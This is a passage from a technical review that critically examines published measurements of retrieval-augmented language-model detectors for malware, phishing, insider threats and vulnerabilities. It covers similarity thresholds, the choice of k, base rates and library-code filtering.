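
Outside Karbab's work, the effect of retrieval has ranged from very large to not visible. One likely reason is that language models' training already covers some threats well.

*RAVEN* offers the cleanest test of this, because the model (Qwen3 32B), the prompt structure and the output format stay the same throughout. One version has no retrieval, and another always includes the documentation that the search returns. In the full system, a separate model call judges whether the retrieved passages are relevant, and the system discards irrelevant ones and rewrites the search query. Each attack type has its own test set of 200 malicious and 200 harmless inputs. The F1 scores were:

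| Attack | Model alone | All retrieved text | Filtered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SQL injection | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Template injection | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection have been well documented for decades, and retrieval could add little to the model's training on them. On template injection, which is less familiar and has more varied inputs, the full system halved the errors, from about 64 to 32 out of 400. The other differences are too small to rely on, because each version ran only once and a difference of 0.01 amounts to about four inputs.

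Filtering may help partly by adding a second judgment of the input, not only by improving the documentation. The relevance judge's prompt instructs it to answer "not relevant" when the input is plain text, a simple HTML tag or a random string without attack syntax, so the judge is partly classifying the input itself. When it rejects the passages, the main model sees less attack material next to a harmless input.

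The largest gain from retrieval came in a task that depends on memorised labels. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for AWS Cloud Threat Detection and Modelling*, Adediran, Awuson-David and Ahmed (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 records (122 from simulated attacks and 78 harmless) from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions on a cloud account. With retrieval, F1 rose from 45% to 79% (80% in the paper's introduction) and accuracy from 46% to 78%. These scores are for naming the right MITRE ATT&CK technique, which is harder than telling malicious records from harmless ones. Calling every record malicious would be right 61% of the time on the easier task.

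The knowledge base held ATT&CK's cloud pages, Amazon's catalogue of threat techniques, threat reports and blog posts. The expert who wrote the reference answers consulted the same ATT&CK pages and catalogue. Retrieval therefore gave the model definitions of the possible answers, while the baseline had to recall them. This is a good use of a knowledge base, but a baseline with the test's nine techniques listed in its prompt would show how much the search itself adds.

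Adediran and colleagues also sorted the remaining errors by cause. They attributed 20% to missing material in the knowledge base, which had little on harmless operations, and 20% to records with more than one defensible answer. In the largest group, the search found relevant material but the model failed to use it properly. This group makes up 60% of the errors in the introduction and conclusion but 26% in the detailed analysis. (Only the 60% figure makes the groups add up to 100%.) They conclude that retrieval quality is the main bottleneck, but by their own definition, the errors in the largest group come from how the model used the retrieved material. In their example, a change to a storage policy gave an outside account access. The search returned the correct page, on transferring data to another account, along with one on disabling logs, and the model chose the latter.

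*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) compares weak and strong models more directly, on detecting insider threats. In these threats, employees or attackers using stolen accounts misuse legitimate access. The system splits each user's activity log into short overlapping windows. One language model scores every window on a list of risk indicators, and another reads the sequence of scores and labels each window benign or malicious. With retrieval, the scoring model also receives the same user's three most similar earlier windows and five numbers that describe how similar they are. The version without retrieval omits these and the instruction to compare, and is otherwise identical. The paper tests both versions with Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on one dataset of insider threats and one of a simulated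 network intrusion. Retrieval mainly helped the weaker model, and the stronger one did about as well without it.

That result fits the idea that good models need less help, but the design may also have made the retrieved history less useful. Each window starts one event after the previous one, and the search covers the previous 500 windows, so the most similar earlier window will often share nearly all its events with the current one. During an attack, the model may therefore be comparing the attack with itself and finding nothing unusual. On the intrusion dataset, the prompt shown for the scoring model also lists the addresses of the attackers' two servers as background. If the version without retrieval kept that line, as its description implies, it already had one of the most useful facts a threat database could supply.

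### What the knowledge base contains

Retrieval did worst in a study of Python packages. Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues (2024), in *MAL-LLM*, built three knowledge bases and tested them one at a time with Llama 3.1 8B:

- 6,220 YARA rules, patterns that scanners use to recognise malware, which a language model had rewritten as plain descriptions. F1 on malicious packages was 0.52.
- 3,474 GitHub security advisories about Python packages. F1 was 0.48.
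- 1,134 installation scripts from malicious packages. F1 was 0.44.

About a quarter of the packages in the dataset were malicious, so flagging every package would score around 0.4. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.59. Ibiyo and colleagues conclude that the RAG technique is at fault, not the data, since even a store of real malicious code did not help.

The experiment does not support that conclusion, because every run with retrieval used a much smaller model than the Llama model it was compared with. No run used Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts without retrieval, so the drop could be due to the model, the retrieval or both.

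The knowledge bases were also badly suited to the job. The advisories describe vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws, and at the time GitHub had no malware advisories for Python packages. The installation scripts were all malicious, so retrieval returned only malicious examples, even for a harmless package. With these scripts as the knowledge base, 65% of the model's alarms were false.

The same study reports 97% accuracy for "few-shot learning", a term that normally means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Ibiyo and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, replacing its last layer with a two-way classifier and training the model on labelled packages. The fine-tuned model also read short descriptions of what the code does instead of the code itself. The result shows that a small model can separate these packages after training, but some of that ability may be specific to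 the dataset. All the harmless packages came from one collection and most of the malicious ones from another, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart.

A knowledge base with only malicious entries can still work if the entries explain why the code is malicious. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, built IntelGuard from security companies' reports. They collected 8,024 web pages and kept the 4,420 that analysed malicious code in detail. GPT-4.1 then extracted the code, a description of its behaviour and the expert's reasons for calling it malicious. One entry describes a package that hid a program inside an image file, and notes that legitimate software that reads images never executes their contents as code. A detector can use that distinction to clear harmless packages as well as to identify malicious ones.

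IntelGuard cuts each package into slices of code around sensitive operations, such as network access or running commands. It searches its knowledge base for entries with similar code and described behaviour, weighting the two equally. The language model then classifies each slice, and IntelGuard flags the package as malicious if any slice is. On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 popular harmless Python packages, IntelGuard was 99.00% accurate with a false-positive rate of 0.50%. GPT-4o-mini without the retrieved knowledge was 96.99% accurate with a false-positive rate of 2.11%. On packages for npm, the main repository of JavaScript software, IntelGuard missed 24 malicious packages and the model alone missed 44.

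The gap was far wider on Python packages that Guo and colleagues had obfuscated, or disguised, with a tool that scrambles names and restructures the code. IntelGuard kept 96.50% accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini fell to 52.82% and missed 880 of 1,041 malicious packages. Searching by behaviour helps to explain why IntelGuard held up. In one example, a disguised command had a code similarity of only 0.42 to its original but a behaviour similarity of 0.93. (The explanations in the store are good but not perfect. Two researchers checked 300 entries, and in those on which they agreed, 89.6% of the statements separating malicious from legitimate behaviour were accurate.)

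The phishing detector of Al Barwani and colleagues stores something that no model could have learned in training, the user's own legitimate mail. They tested four models on 250 legitimate and 250 phishing emails:

| Model | False-positive rate without retrieval | With retrieval | F1 without retrieval | With retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 4% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
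| Mistral Saba | 36% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 32% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Every model already caught at least 98% of the phishing emails without retrieval. The whole improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms, as expected when models are given examples of a user's normal mail.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The version with retrieval also received reputation reports on senders' domains and links, and the table does not separate the effects of the two kinds of evidence. The legitimate test emails came from the same pool of mailboxes as the stored emails, while the phishing emails came from public collections and security feeds. A test email that resembled the stored ones was therefore almost certain to be legitimate, which would not be true if an attacker had copied a colleague's style.

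### How strong the baseline is

The gain from retrieval also depends on how well the model performs without it. When Ryan and colleagues asked 13 language models to detect malicious Python packages in the same small sample without retrieval, mean F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Almost any knowledge base could greatly improve the weakest model's score, but the strongest model had little room to improve.

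IntelGuard runs on GPT-4.1-mini, while its baseline is the older GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, so the comparison changes both the model and the retrieval. Guo and colleagues also tested SocketAI, a detector without retrieval that examines each file in three stages, using GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. SocketAI was 84.13% accurate on the disguised packages, so IntelGuard's lead over it is about 12 points, compared with the 44-point lead over GPT-4o-mini that the paper emphasises. Accuracy also varies widely between the two systems without retrieval. SocketAI was about 31 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone on the disguised packages, but about 7 points less accurate on the ordinary ones (90.30% against 96.99%). Running IntelGuard with GPT-4.1-mini and an empty knowledge base would show how much the stored reasoning contributes.

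Scores for conventional baselines can be just as unstable. ResNeXt+ scores 97.1% in Karbab's MAGMA paper and 92.0% in the AsmRAG paper, although both papers describe their corpus in the same terms. The 5.1-point difference is almost four times MAGMA's lead over ResNeXt+, and nearly twice what the language model adds to the neighbours. The papers might have used different test samples or trained the classifier differently. Until someone explains the difference, scores from the two papers are not comparable, and AsmRAG's advantage over ResNeXt+ may partly come from testing against a weak version of it.

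In MAGMA's own table, ResNeXt+ outscored both the neighbours alone and the neighbours with one model call, although it uses neither a knowledge base nor a language model and takes 0.8 seconds per program. Comparing a retrieval system only with a language model can therefore be misleading.

### What older and smaller models can show

The language models in all these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small enough to run on one computer. Models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger, so the scores without retrieval are probably lower than a current model would get. MAGMA's 79.6% comes from Gemma 3 27B reading a few functions out of context. A current model that could explore the whole program might do far better, which would shrink the 16-point advantage from the neighbours.

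The benefit of retrieval is most likely to fade for public knowledge. Template-injection tutorials, the ATT&CK catalogue and public test sets are on the open web, and newer models will tend to recall them better. If a model was trained on a test set's malicious packages or their published analyses, its score without retrieval will overstate how well it classifies new threats.

Facts a model cannot have seen, such as a user's correspondence, an organisation's normal activity or malware found last week, should remain useful. There is still little evidence for this. The phishing result supports this claim, but the stronger model in Alghamdi and colleagues gained little from a user's own history, perhaps because of how their search chose the windows.

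Weaker models do not always gain the most from retrieval. In the phishing test, Gemma 2 9B had the worst score without retrieval and also the smallest improvement. Mistral Saba started only slightly ahead of it and gained more than three times as much. A model has to be good enough to use the evidence it receives, so the fact that retrieval failed with Llama 3.1 8B in Ibiyo and colleagues' study is weak evidence that it would fail with a better model.

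MAGMA's 95.8% for a vote among the neighbours alone does not depend on the language model that is later given them. It changes only with the embedding model and the stored code. Rerunning the version without retrieval on a current language model would therefore be an easy way to find out how much of the advantage is left.

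## Measurements of similarity thresholds and the number of neighbours

The operator of any system that classifies by comparison with stored examples must choose how many neighbours to retrieve, how similar they must be, and what share of them must be malicious to trigger a flag. Karbab measured the effects of some of these choices for both AsmRAG and MAGMA. The measurements are useful, but several support weaker conclusions than the papers draw.

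### AsmRAG's two thresholds

Karbab tried eight values of AsmRAG's vote threshold and six of its file threshold (the share of flagged functions above which a program counts as malicious) on validation programs first seen between June 2022 and May 2023. The paper prints eight of the 48 combinations:

| Vote threshold | File threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
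| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.941 | 2.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.934 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 1.6% |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.954 | 1.1% |
| 0.70 (chosen) | 0.15 | 0.972 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.981 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.984 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.989 | 0.907 | 0.946 | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.928 | 0.1% |

The chosen setting has the highest F1 among those that flag fewer than 1% of harmless functions. Karbab writes that values below 0.60 exceed this limit, but the table shows 1.1% at 0.65, so 0.70 is the lowest tested value that meets it. The strictest setting raises precision from 0.972 to 0.993 but also raises the share of malware missed from 5.2% to 12.8%. Both thresholds differ between these two settings, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes to the increase in missed malware.

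Karbab aims for good retrieval at k = 20 but never states which k the vote used. It was almost certainly larger than five. With five neighbours and similarities between 0.80 and 0.95, vote thresholds of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 would all require four malicious neighbours and so flag the same functions, but in the table they flag 1.1%, 0.8% and 0.5% of the harmless ones. If k was 20, each 0.05 increase in the threshold requires about one more malicious neighbour.

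The file threshold matters less. Karbab reports that any value from 0.10 to 0.20 keeps F1 within 1% of the best. A simple explanation is that malicious and harmless programs are far apart. AsmRAG flagged 89.2% of the functions from malicious programs on the test set, against 0.8% of harmless functions in validation. A cutoff of 0.10 or 0.20 falls between the two groups, so moving it affects only the few unusual programs there. Karbab instead takes the result as a sign that the verdict depends on whether confident malicious functions exist, not on their exact share, but the rule uses only the share.

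The chosen thresholds still worked well on newer programs, first seen from June 2023 onwards, with precision again at 97.2% and recall at 95.8%. This is good evidence that Karbab did not fit the thresholds too closely to the validation set.

### What Recall@k leaves out

Karbab measured Recall@k on all functions from malicious test programs that remained after library filtering, counting a query as a success if at least one neighbour came from the same malware family.

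| Queries | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All families | 0.871 | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| Families with over 1,000 programs | 0.902 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Families with 500 programs or fewer | 0.748 | 0.863 | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.971 |

Recall@k never falls as k grows, because the twenty nearest neighbours include the five nearest. Choosing k by recall@k alone would therefore always favour the largest value available.

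The figure at k = 20 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because common families turn up by chance. Virlock accounts for 4.1% of the programs. If its share of stored functions is similar, twenty functions drawn at random would include at least one from Virlock 57% of the time, while a single random function would come from Virlock only 4% of the time. The 0.871 at k = 1 is therefore much stronger evidence that the embeddings carry information about families.

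Rare families gain the most from a larger k, but a larger k can also let harmless neighbours outvote their few stored copies. Suppose the store holds six close copies of a rare family's routine. At k = 5, all five neighbours are malicious and the system flags the function. At k = 20, the search returns the six copies and fourteen other functions. If those fourteen are harmless, the malicious share is 0.30 and the system does not flag the function, although Recall@20 counts the query as a success.

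A small k makes the vote more sensitive to wrong labels, and labels inherited from whole files are often wrong. One mislabelled neighbour shifts the vote by about 0.20 at k = 5 and by 0.05 at k = 20. The vote and the explanation can use different values of k, because the search returns a ranked list. A system could take its vote from the first ten entries and look for a matching example among the first fifty. To choose k for the vote, an operator needs to know how many of the neighbours have the right label, which the table doesn't include. The table also covers only malicious queries, so it doesn't show how often a harmless function has malicious nearest neighbours.

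### MAGMA's sweep and its similarity threshold

Karbab tested MAGMA with k = 5, 10, 20 and 30. F1 was at least 97.8% at every setting and highest, at 98.4%, with the default of 10. If the test set had 500 programs, as the published percentages suggest, the best and worst settings differ by about three programs.

This stability doesn't carry over to AsmRAG. Because MAGMA retrieves up to k/2 neighbours of each label, raising k adds both malicious and harmless neighbours and cannot bury a rare malicious match under harmless ones. MAGMA's language model can also ignore the less relevant functions. Karbab reports no sweep for the neighbours' vote alone.

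The neighbours had a mean similarity of 0.847, and all of them scored above the threshold of 0.70, but this does not show that the threshold removes irrelevant matches. If Karbab measured similarity after applying the threshold, every remaining neighbour had to score above 0.70, and if the measurements came first, the threshold removed nothing.

The similarity threshold of 0.70 probably had almost no effect, because the similarities have a standard deviation of only 0.042. The threshold is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so if the similarities are normally distributed, about one neighbour in 4,000 would fall below it. Karbab lists 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as values for a sweep but reports no results for it. On the same assumption, the three lower values would give nearly identical neighbours, while 0.8 would drop about 13% of them, so only 0.8 would test whether the threshold matters.

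The paper does not report the typical similarity score between unrelated functions under its embedding model. If that score is 0.50, then 0.847 is a close match, but if it is 0.80, most of the retrieved evidence could be noise.

### Errors at the edge of the vote

Karbab also recorded how decisive the neighbours' vote was, as the winning label's share of the total similarity:

| Outcome | Average share | Range |
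| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correctly classified | 0.584 | 0.512 to 0.731 |
| Harmless, correctly classified | 0.612 | 0.508 to 0.904 |
| Harmless, classified as malicious | 0.506 | 0.500 to 0.514 |
| Malicious, classified as harmless | 0.509 | 0.502 to 0.518 |

The wrong verdicts were nearly ties. With five neighbours on each side and an overall mean cosine similarity of 0.847, a share of 0.506 means that the malicious neighbours averaged about 0.857 and the benign ones 0.837. The verdict was decided by this gap of 0.02, half the standard deviation of the similarities.

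The vote shares for correct calls are harder to reconcile with the method. With five neighbours of each label, the vote formula caps the share at 0.588, yet the average for harmless functions is 0.612 and the ranges reach 0.731 and 0.904. Even the average of 0.584 would require nearly all the neighbours on one side to be exact copies. The losing side must therefore have had fewer than five neighbours in many of these votes.

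The narrow spread suggests that the similarity threshold removed very few of the missing neighbours. More likely, the search takes the ten nearest functions overall and then keeps at most five of each label, so that seven benign and three malicious neighbours become five and three. This still doesn't explain 0.904. Five neighbours at similarity 1 against one at 0.70 give 0.877, five against none give 1, and no value in between is possible. An average over a program's several functions could produce 0.904, and so could a search that didn't balance the labels and returned nine benign neighbours out of ten.

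It matters which of these is true, because a margin that comes from missing neighbours changes with k and the balancing rule. Anyone who changed either setting would then have to measure Karbab's suggested cutoff of 0.52 again.

### What a cosine similarity measures

Similarity thresholds differ widely because they are used for different purposes. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* uses a deliberately loose threshold of 0.5 to admit background documents to a prompt, in order to expose distracting material. MAGMA uses 0.70 to admit functions as evidence. AsmRAG uses 0.95 to identify functions that are copies of library code and can be removed.

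The similarity score also depends on how the system builds its embeddings. AsmRAG and MAGMA both use Qwen3-Embedding, but MAGMA joins an assembly embedding to a pseudocode embedding. If both parts have length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined embeddings is the average of their assembly and pseudocode similarities. A score of 0.70 could then come from 0.90 on the pseudocode and 0.50 on the assembly, or from 0.70 on both. In AsmRAG, 0.70 would refer to assembly alone.

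Changing the embedding model shifts the similarity scale further, as Tacheny's comparison showed. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* tested two embedding models at the same threshold of 0.5. Retrieval lowered the score of GPT-OSS's explanations from 0.841 to 0.818 with the small embedding model and raised it to 0.849 with the larger one. The threshold is only one possible cause of this difference, because the two embedding models also rank documents differently and the score measures resemblance to explanations that GPT-5.1 wrote without retrieval.

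A fixed similarity threshold also tends to let more neighbours through as the store grows, because each new entry is another possible close match. A threshold that let three through in the first year might let thirty through in the third.

The cosine of two learned embeddings doesn't always measure similarity. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for some linear recommender systems, which learn embeddings for users and items so that the dot product of the two predicts what a user will like. In these models, stretching one dimension of every item embedding and shrinking the same dimension of every user embedding by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two items.

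Two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item embedding by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user embedding by 3 leaves every dot product between a user and an item unchanged. But the two items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 8/10 = 0.8. The training data give no reason to prefer either value. In the most extreme case that Steck and colleagues derive, every item is similar only to itself.

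Their proof covers linear models trained in a particular way. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training causes the problem, not cosine similarity itself. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does for many search models, stretching a dimension would break that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

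(Bouhsine's proof has a gap. Scaled to length 1, the two items above are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and stretching can turn them into (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which also have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. A large and varied set of items rules this out, so the conclusion holds in practice.)

The reply supports the ranking of neighbours but doesn't give any particular similarity score a fixed meaning. A model could rank perfectly and still place all its scores between 0.80 and 0.95. Scores may also be biased within one model. In a regression on pairs of word uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that cosine similarity fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. A word a thousand times more common would therefore score about 0.10 lower for equally good matches. Nobody has shown whether common code idioms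 behave the same way, but if they do, one threshold would be too strict for some functions and too loose for others.

### What embedding search cannot return

A different limit concerns which sets of neighbours a search can return at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the number of dimensions restricts them. Suppose the store has n items, and for every possible set of k items there should be some query that returns exactly that set, with each member scoring at least 2γ above everything outside it. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

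d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each set needs its own query, the queries have to keep a minimum distance from each other, and only so many such points fit into d dimensions.

For a million stored functions, k = 20 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 98 dimensions. AsmRAG's embeddings have 4,096, which satisfies the bound, although real models need far more than the minimum. A malware search also only needs to retrieve sets of functions that share some logic, not every possible combination.

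The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and asked who likes a given thing. Each question had two right answers. The best embedding models, including the Qwen3 family that AsmRAG and MAGMA use, had trouble finding even 20% of the answers within their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model found fewer than 60% of the answers in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions at once, answered every question correctly.

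That supports using embeddings only to shortlist candidates, which a language model then compares with the query, as in MAGMA. Keyword search did very well on the original questions, but when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things with synonyms, its score fell by 89%, while the Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 39%. Disguised malware poses a problem similar to the synonym test, which is a reason to keep the embeddings despite their limits.

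### Nearly identical code with opposite labels

Similarity is least useful when a tiny change reverses the right answer. Software vulnerabilities are the clearest case, because a repaired function usually differs from the faulty one by a few lines. *Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) collects such pairs from the Linux kernel. In one pair, the repair moves a single statement into a section of code that a lock protects.

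They scored detectors by accuracy and by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the detector judges both versions correctly. LineVul, a trained detector with 0.99 accuracy on an older benchmark, scored 0.50 here, no better than guessing. For GPT-4 the results were:

| Setup | Accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| With similar code retrieved | 0.50 | 0.01 |
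| With retrieved causes and repairs (Vul-RAG) | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Retrieving similar code made GPT-4 no better at telling the two versions apart. With an accuracy of 0.50 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.01, it must have given both versions the same answer in about 98% of pairs. This is expected, because two nearly identical queries have nearly the same neighbours. No similarity threshold helps either, because both versions fall on the same side of it.

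For each past vulnerability, Vul-RAG stores a language model's explanation of what the function does, what caused the fault and how the repair fixed it. Given new code, the system retrieves entries for functions with a similar purpose and checks them one at a time. It calls the code vulnerable if the cause is present and the repair is absent. The similarity search only has to find entries on the right topic, because the language model then checks the code for the cause and the repair.

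In *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026) reran the system on 586 pairs, using open models and the original knowledge base. Pairwise accuracy levelled off at about 0.30, a modest improvement over the 0.25 expected from random guessing. They conclude that better models alone do not help much. However, the newer models they tested have at most about 33 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so the plateau may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

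The comparison with 0.25 also understates what the system can do. The best published result, from GPT-4o, has a pairwise accuracy of 0.32 and an average accuracy of 0.58 over the two classes. Those figures imply that the model judged 32% of pairs correctly, got 16% backwards and gave both versions the same label in the other 52%. Random guessing would get 25% right and 25% backwards. The model's main weakness is that it often fails to separate a pair, but when it separates one, it is right about twice as often as it is wrong.

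Training the embedding model is another possible remedy. *PatchCon* (2026) trains with vulnerable and repaired versions as "hard negatives", examples that look alike but that the model must learn to place far apart, and gives these pairs extra weight. An off-the-shelf model such as Qwen3-Embedding cannot be expected to separate them, since by any ordinary standard they are the same code.

Malware stores have a version of this problem too. Karbab found that MAGMA's false alarms were mostly legitimate programs with encryption or compression routines, network diagnostic tools, and software that generates code while running. These programs do things that some malware also does.

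Labels inherited from whole files can produce exact duplicates with opposite labels. If a virus such as Neshta has infected an ordinary program, every function that passes the library filter enters AsmRAG's store as malicious. If the clean program is also in the store, identical functions appear under both labels, with a similarity of 1. The vote depends on how many copies of each program the store holds, so ten infected copies would outvote one clean copy. AsmRAG flagged only 0.8% of harmless functions in validation, so this can't be common in Karbab's data, but a popular program that a virus often infects would be at risk of being flagged.

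### The real share of malicious files

Malware is far rarer in ordinary traffic than in Karbab's corpus, so precision is much lower in use. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share π of malicious files, it is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

MAGMA catches 98.4% of malware and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless programs. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, then in a set of 100,000 files it catches about 98 of the 100 malicious files and wrongly flags about 1,598 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then about 6%, compared with 98.4% on a test set that is half malware.

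The same formula changes which of AsmRAG's thresholds looks best. If the validation set has the same mix as the whole corpus, the published precision and recall imply these false-positive rates for whole programs:

| Vote and file thresholds | Harmless programs flagged | Malware caught | Real share of alarms at 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 and 0.10 | 6.0% | 96.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 and 0.15 | 1.9% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
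| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.7% | 90.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.85 and 0.25 | 0.4% | 87.2% | 17% |

In the grid search, moving from the chosen setting to the strictest one improved precision by only 2.1 points and lowered F1. When one file in 1,000 is malicious, the same change cuts false alarms by more than three quarters and raises F1 from 0.09 to 0.28. The threshold with the best F1 therefore depends partly on the share of malicious files in the validation set, and will probably differ for an operator with a different share.

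### Choosing k and the thresholds

Measurements should start from a split by date, like the one Karbab used for AsmRAG's data. The store should hold only what was known before a certain day, the validation set should come from the months after it, and the test set from later still. A random split would put close relatives of the test items in the store and make a loose threshold look safe. MAGMA's evaluation is weaker here. Karbab describes a split by date but also "seed-controlled disjoint sampling", which suggests a random draw. Karbab also measured the trade-off for the conflict threshold on the test set.

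A reliable similarity threshold requires labelled pairs. An operator can measure the similarities of functions known to be unrelated and set the threshold above nearly all of them. Simoni and Saracino, in *Cybersecurity with LLMs and RAGs*, propose a shortcut that needs no labels. They run test queries, collect the similarities of the best matches and use the median as the threshold for long texts, or the third quartile for other material. Unlike a fixed threshold of 0.70, this adapts to each embedding model and store. But the median always rejects half of the collected matches, and the third quartile rejects three quarters, regardless of how good the matches are.

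The natural constraint on the vote is the number of false alarms that analysts can handle. A team that scans 10,000 files a day and can clear 20 false alarms needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. None of AsmRAG's published settings achieves a rate that low. Karbab's limit of 1% applies to harmless functions, but analysts receive whole programs.

Referrals also take analysts' time. At MAGMA's default setting, 1,000 ordinary files with one malicious file among them would produce about 15 false alarms and, if the published rate of 4.2% holds, 42 referrals. That rate comes from a test with far more malware than normal, so the real number could be quite different, but referrals could easily take more of the analysts' time than alarms.

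Low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to verify. If MAGMA's 1.6% rate comes from four false alarms among 250 harmless programs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%, and the share of alarms in the example above that are real could be anywhere from about 18% down to 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to test about 3,000 harmless programs without a single false alarm.

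Conformal prediction, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use to decide when to refer an item, can turn the false-alarm budget into a guarantee. The operator sets aside n harmless programs that played no part in building the store or choosing k, and computes each one's score, such as AsmRAG's share of flagged functions. A new program's p-value is

p = (1 + number of set-aside programs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

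The system flags the program if p is at most ε. The chance of flagging a harmless program is then at most ε, regardless of the embedding model or the distribution of its similarities. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so setting ε to 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless programs, and with exactly 999, the system flags only programs that score above all of them.

New compilers and libraries gradually undermine the assumption that the order of the examples doesn't matter, so the operator has to refresh the set. The guarantee is also an average over all harmless programs, so encryption tools could have a false-alarm rate of 5% while the rate for everything else stays near zero.

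The corresponding guarantee for malware, a limit on the share missed, is much less reliable because malware authors, unlike developers of harmless software, write their programs to change the detector's error rate. Even with a limit on false positives, the share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate of malware. If ε is 0.1%, one file in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 90% of malware, about 47% of alarms would be real.

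## Measurements of boilerplate filtering

Two programs can share a function because one derives from the other or because both use the same library. A nearest-neighbour search returns a close match in either case. Karbab gives the example of printf, C's text-formatting function. If a harmless program contains the same compiled copy of printf as a stored malware family, the match is almost perfect but is no evidence that the program is malicious.

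Most copies of printf do little harm in AsmRAG's vote because harmless programs contain them too, so their neighbours have mixed labels. But versions that occur mainly in malware, for instance because its developers favoured an old compiler, can cause false positives. Suppose a harmless program has 60 functions, ten of them such library routines. If the vote flags only those ten, the flagged share is 10/60 = 0.17, which is above the file threshold of 0.15, so AsmRAG classifies the program as malicious. If a filter removes the ten before the vote, the share is zero.

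Hand-written rules have the same problem. *capa 2.0* (Ballenthin, Raabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source tool that uses rules to list what a program can do. One rule flagged cpuid, an instruction that reports the processor's features. Malware uses it to check whether it is running in an analyst's virtual machine, but Microsoft's optimised routine for copying memory also uses it, so the instruction appeared in about 15% of all programs. capa now recognises that routine as library code and skips it. It recognised 28% of the 186,000 functions in 206 test programs as library code.

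### Recognising library code

The simplest filter discards any function whose exact hash is on a list of known library code. Changing one byte changes the whole hash, so a recompiled library usually no longer matches the list. Google Project Zero's *Helping researchers find 0ld days* (2018) shows very different output from two compilers for the same code from unrar, a program that unpacks archives. McKee, Burow and Payer report in *Accurate Compiler and Optimization Independent Function Identification* that even the assembly code of strlen, which only measures the length of a piece of text, can change by up to 70%.

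Hashes still match many functions. *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis* (2025) points out that some functions are so simple that they compile to identical instructions at different optimisation levels. Plohmann (2023) adds in *Applied one-to-many code similarity analysis using MCRIT* that library code copied into a program is often identical byte for byte. The MCRIT toolkit masks the addresses in a function before hashing it, so moving the function doesn't change the hash. It also computes a looser fingerprint made of many small values. Two functions that agree on 12 of 16 values count as 75% similar.

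capa relies on FLIRT, a signature method that dates from 1996. Its signatures cover Microsoft's standard libraries for every major version of Visual Studio from 6 to 2019, so capa copes with recompilation by listing what each common compiler produces.

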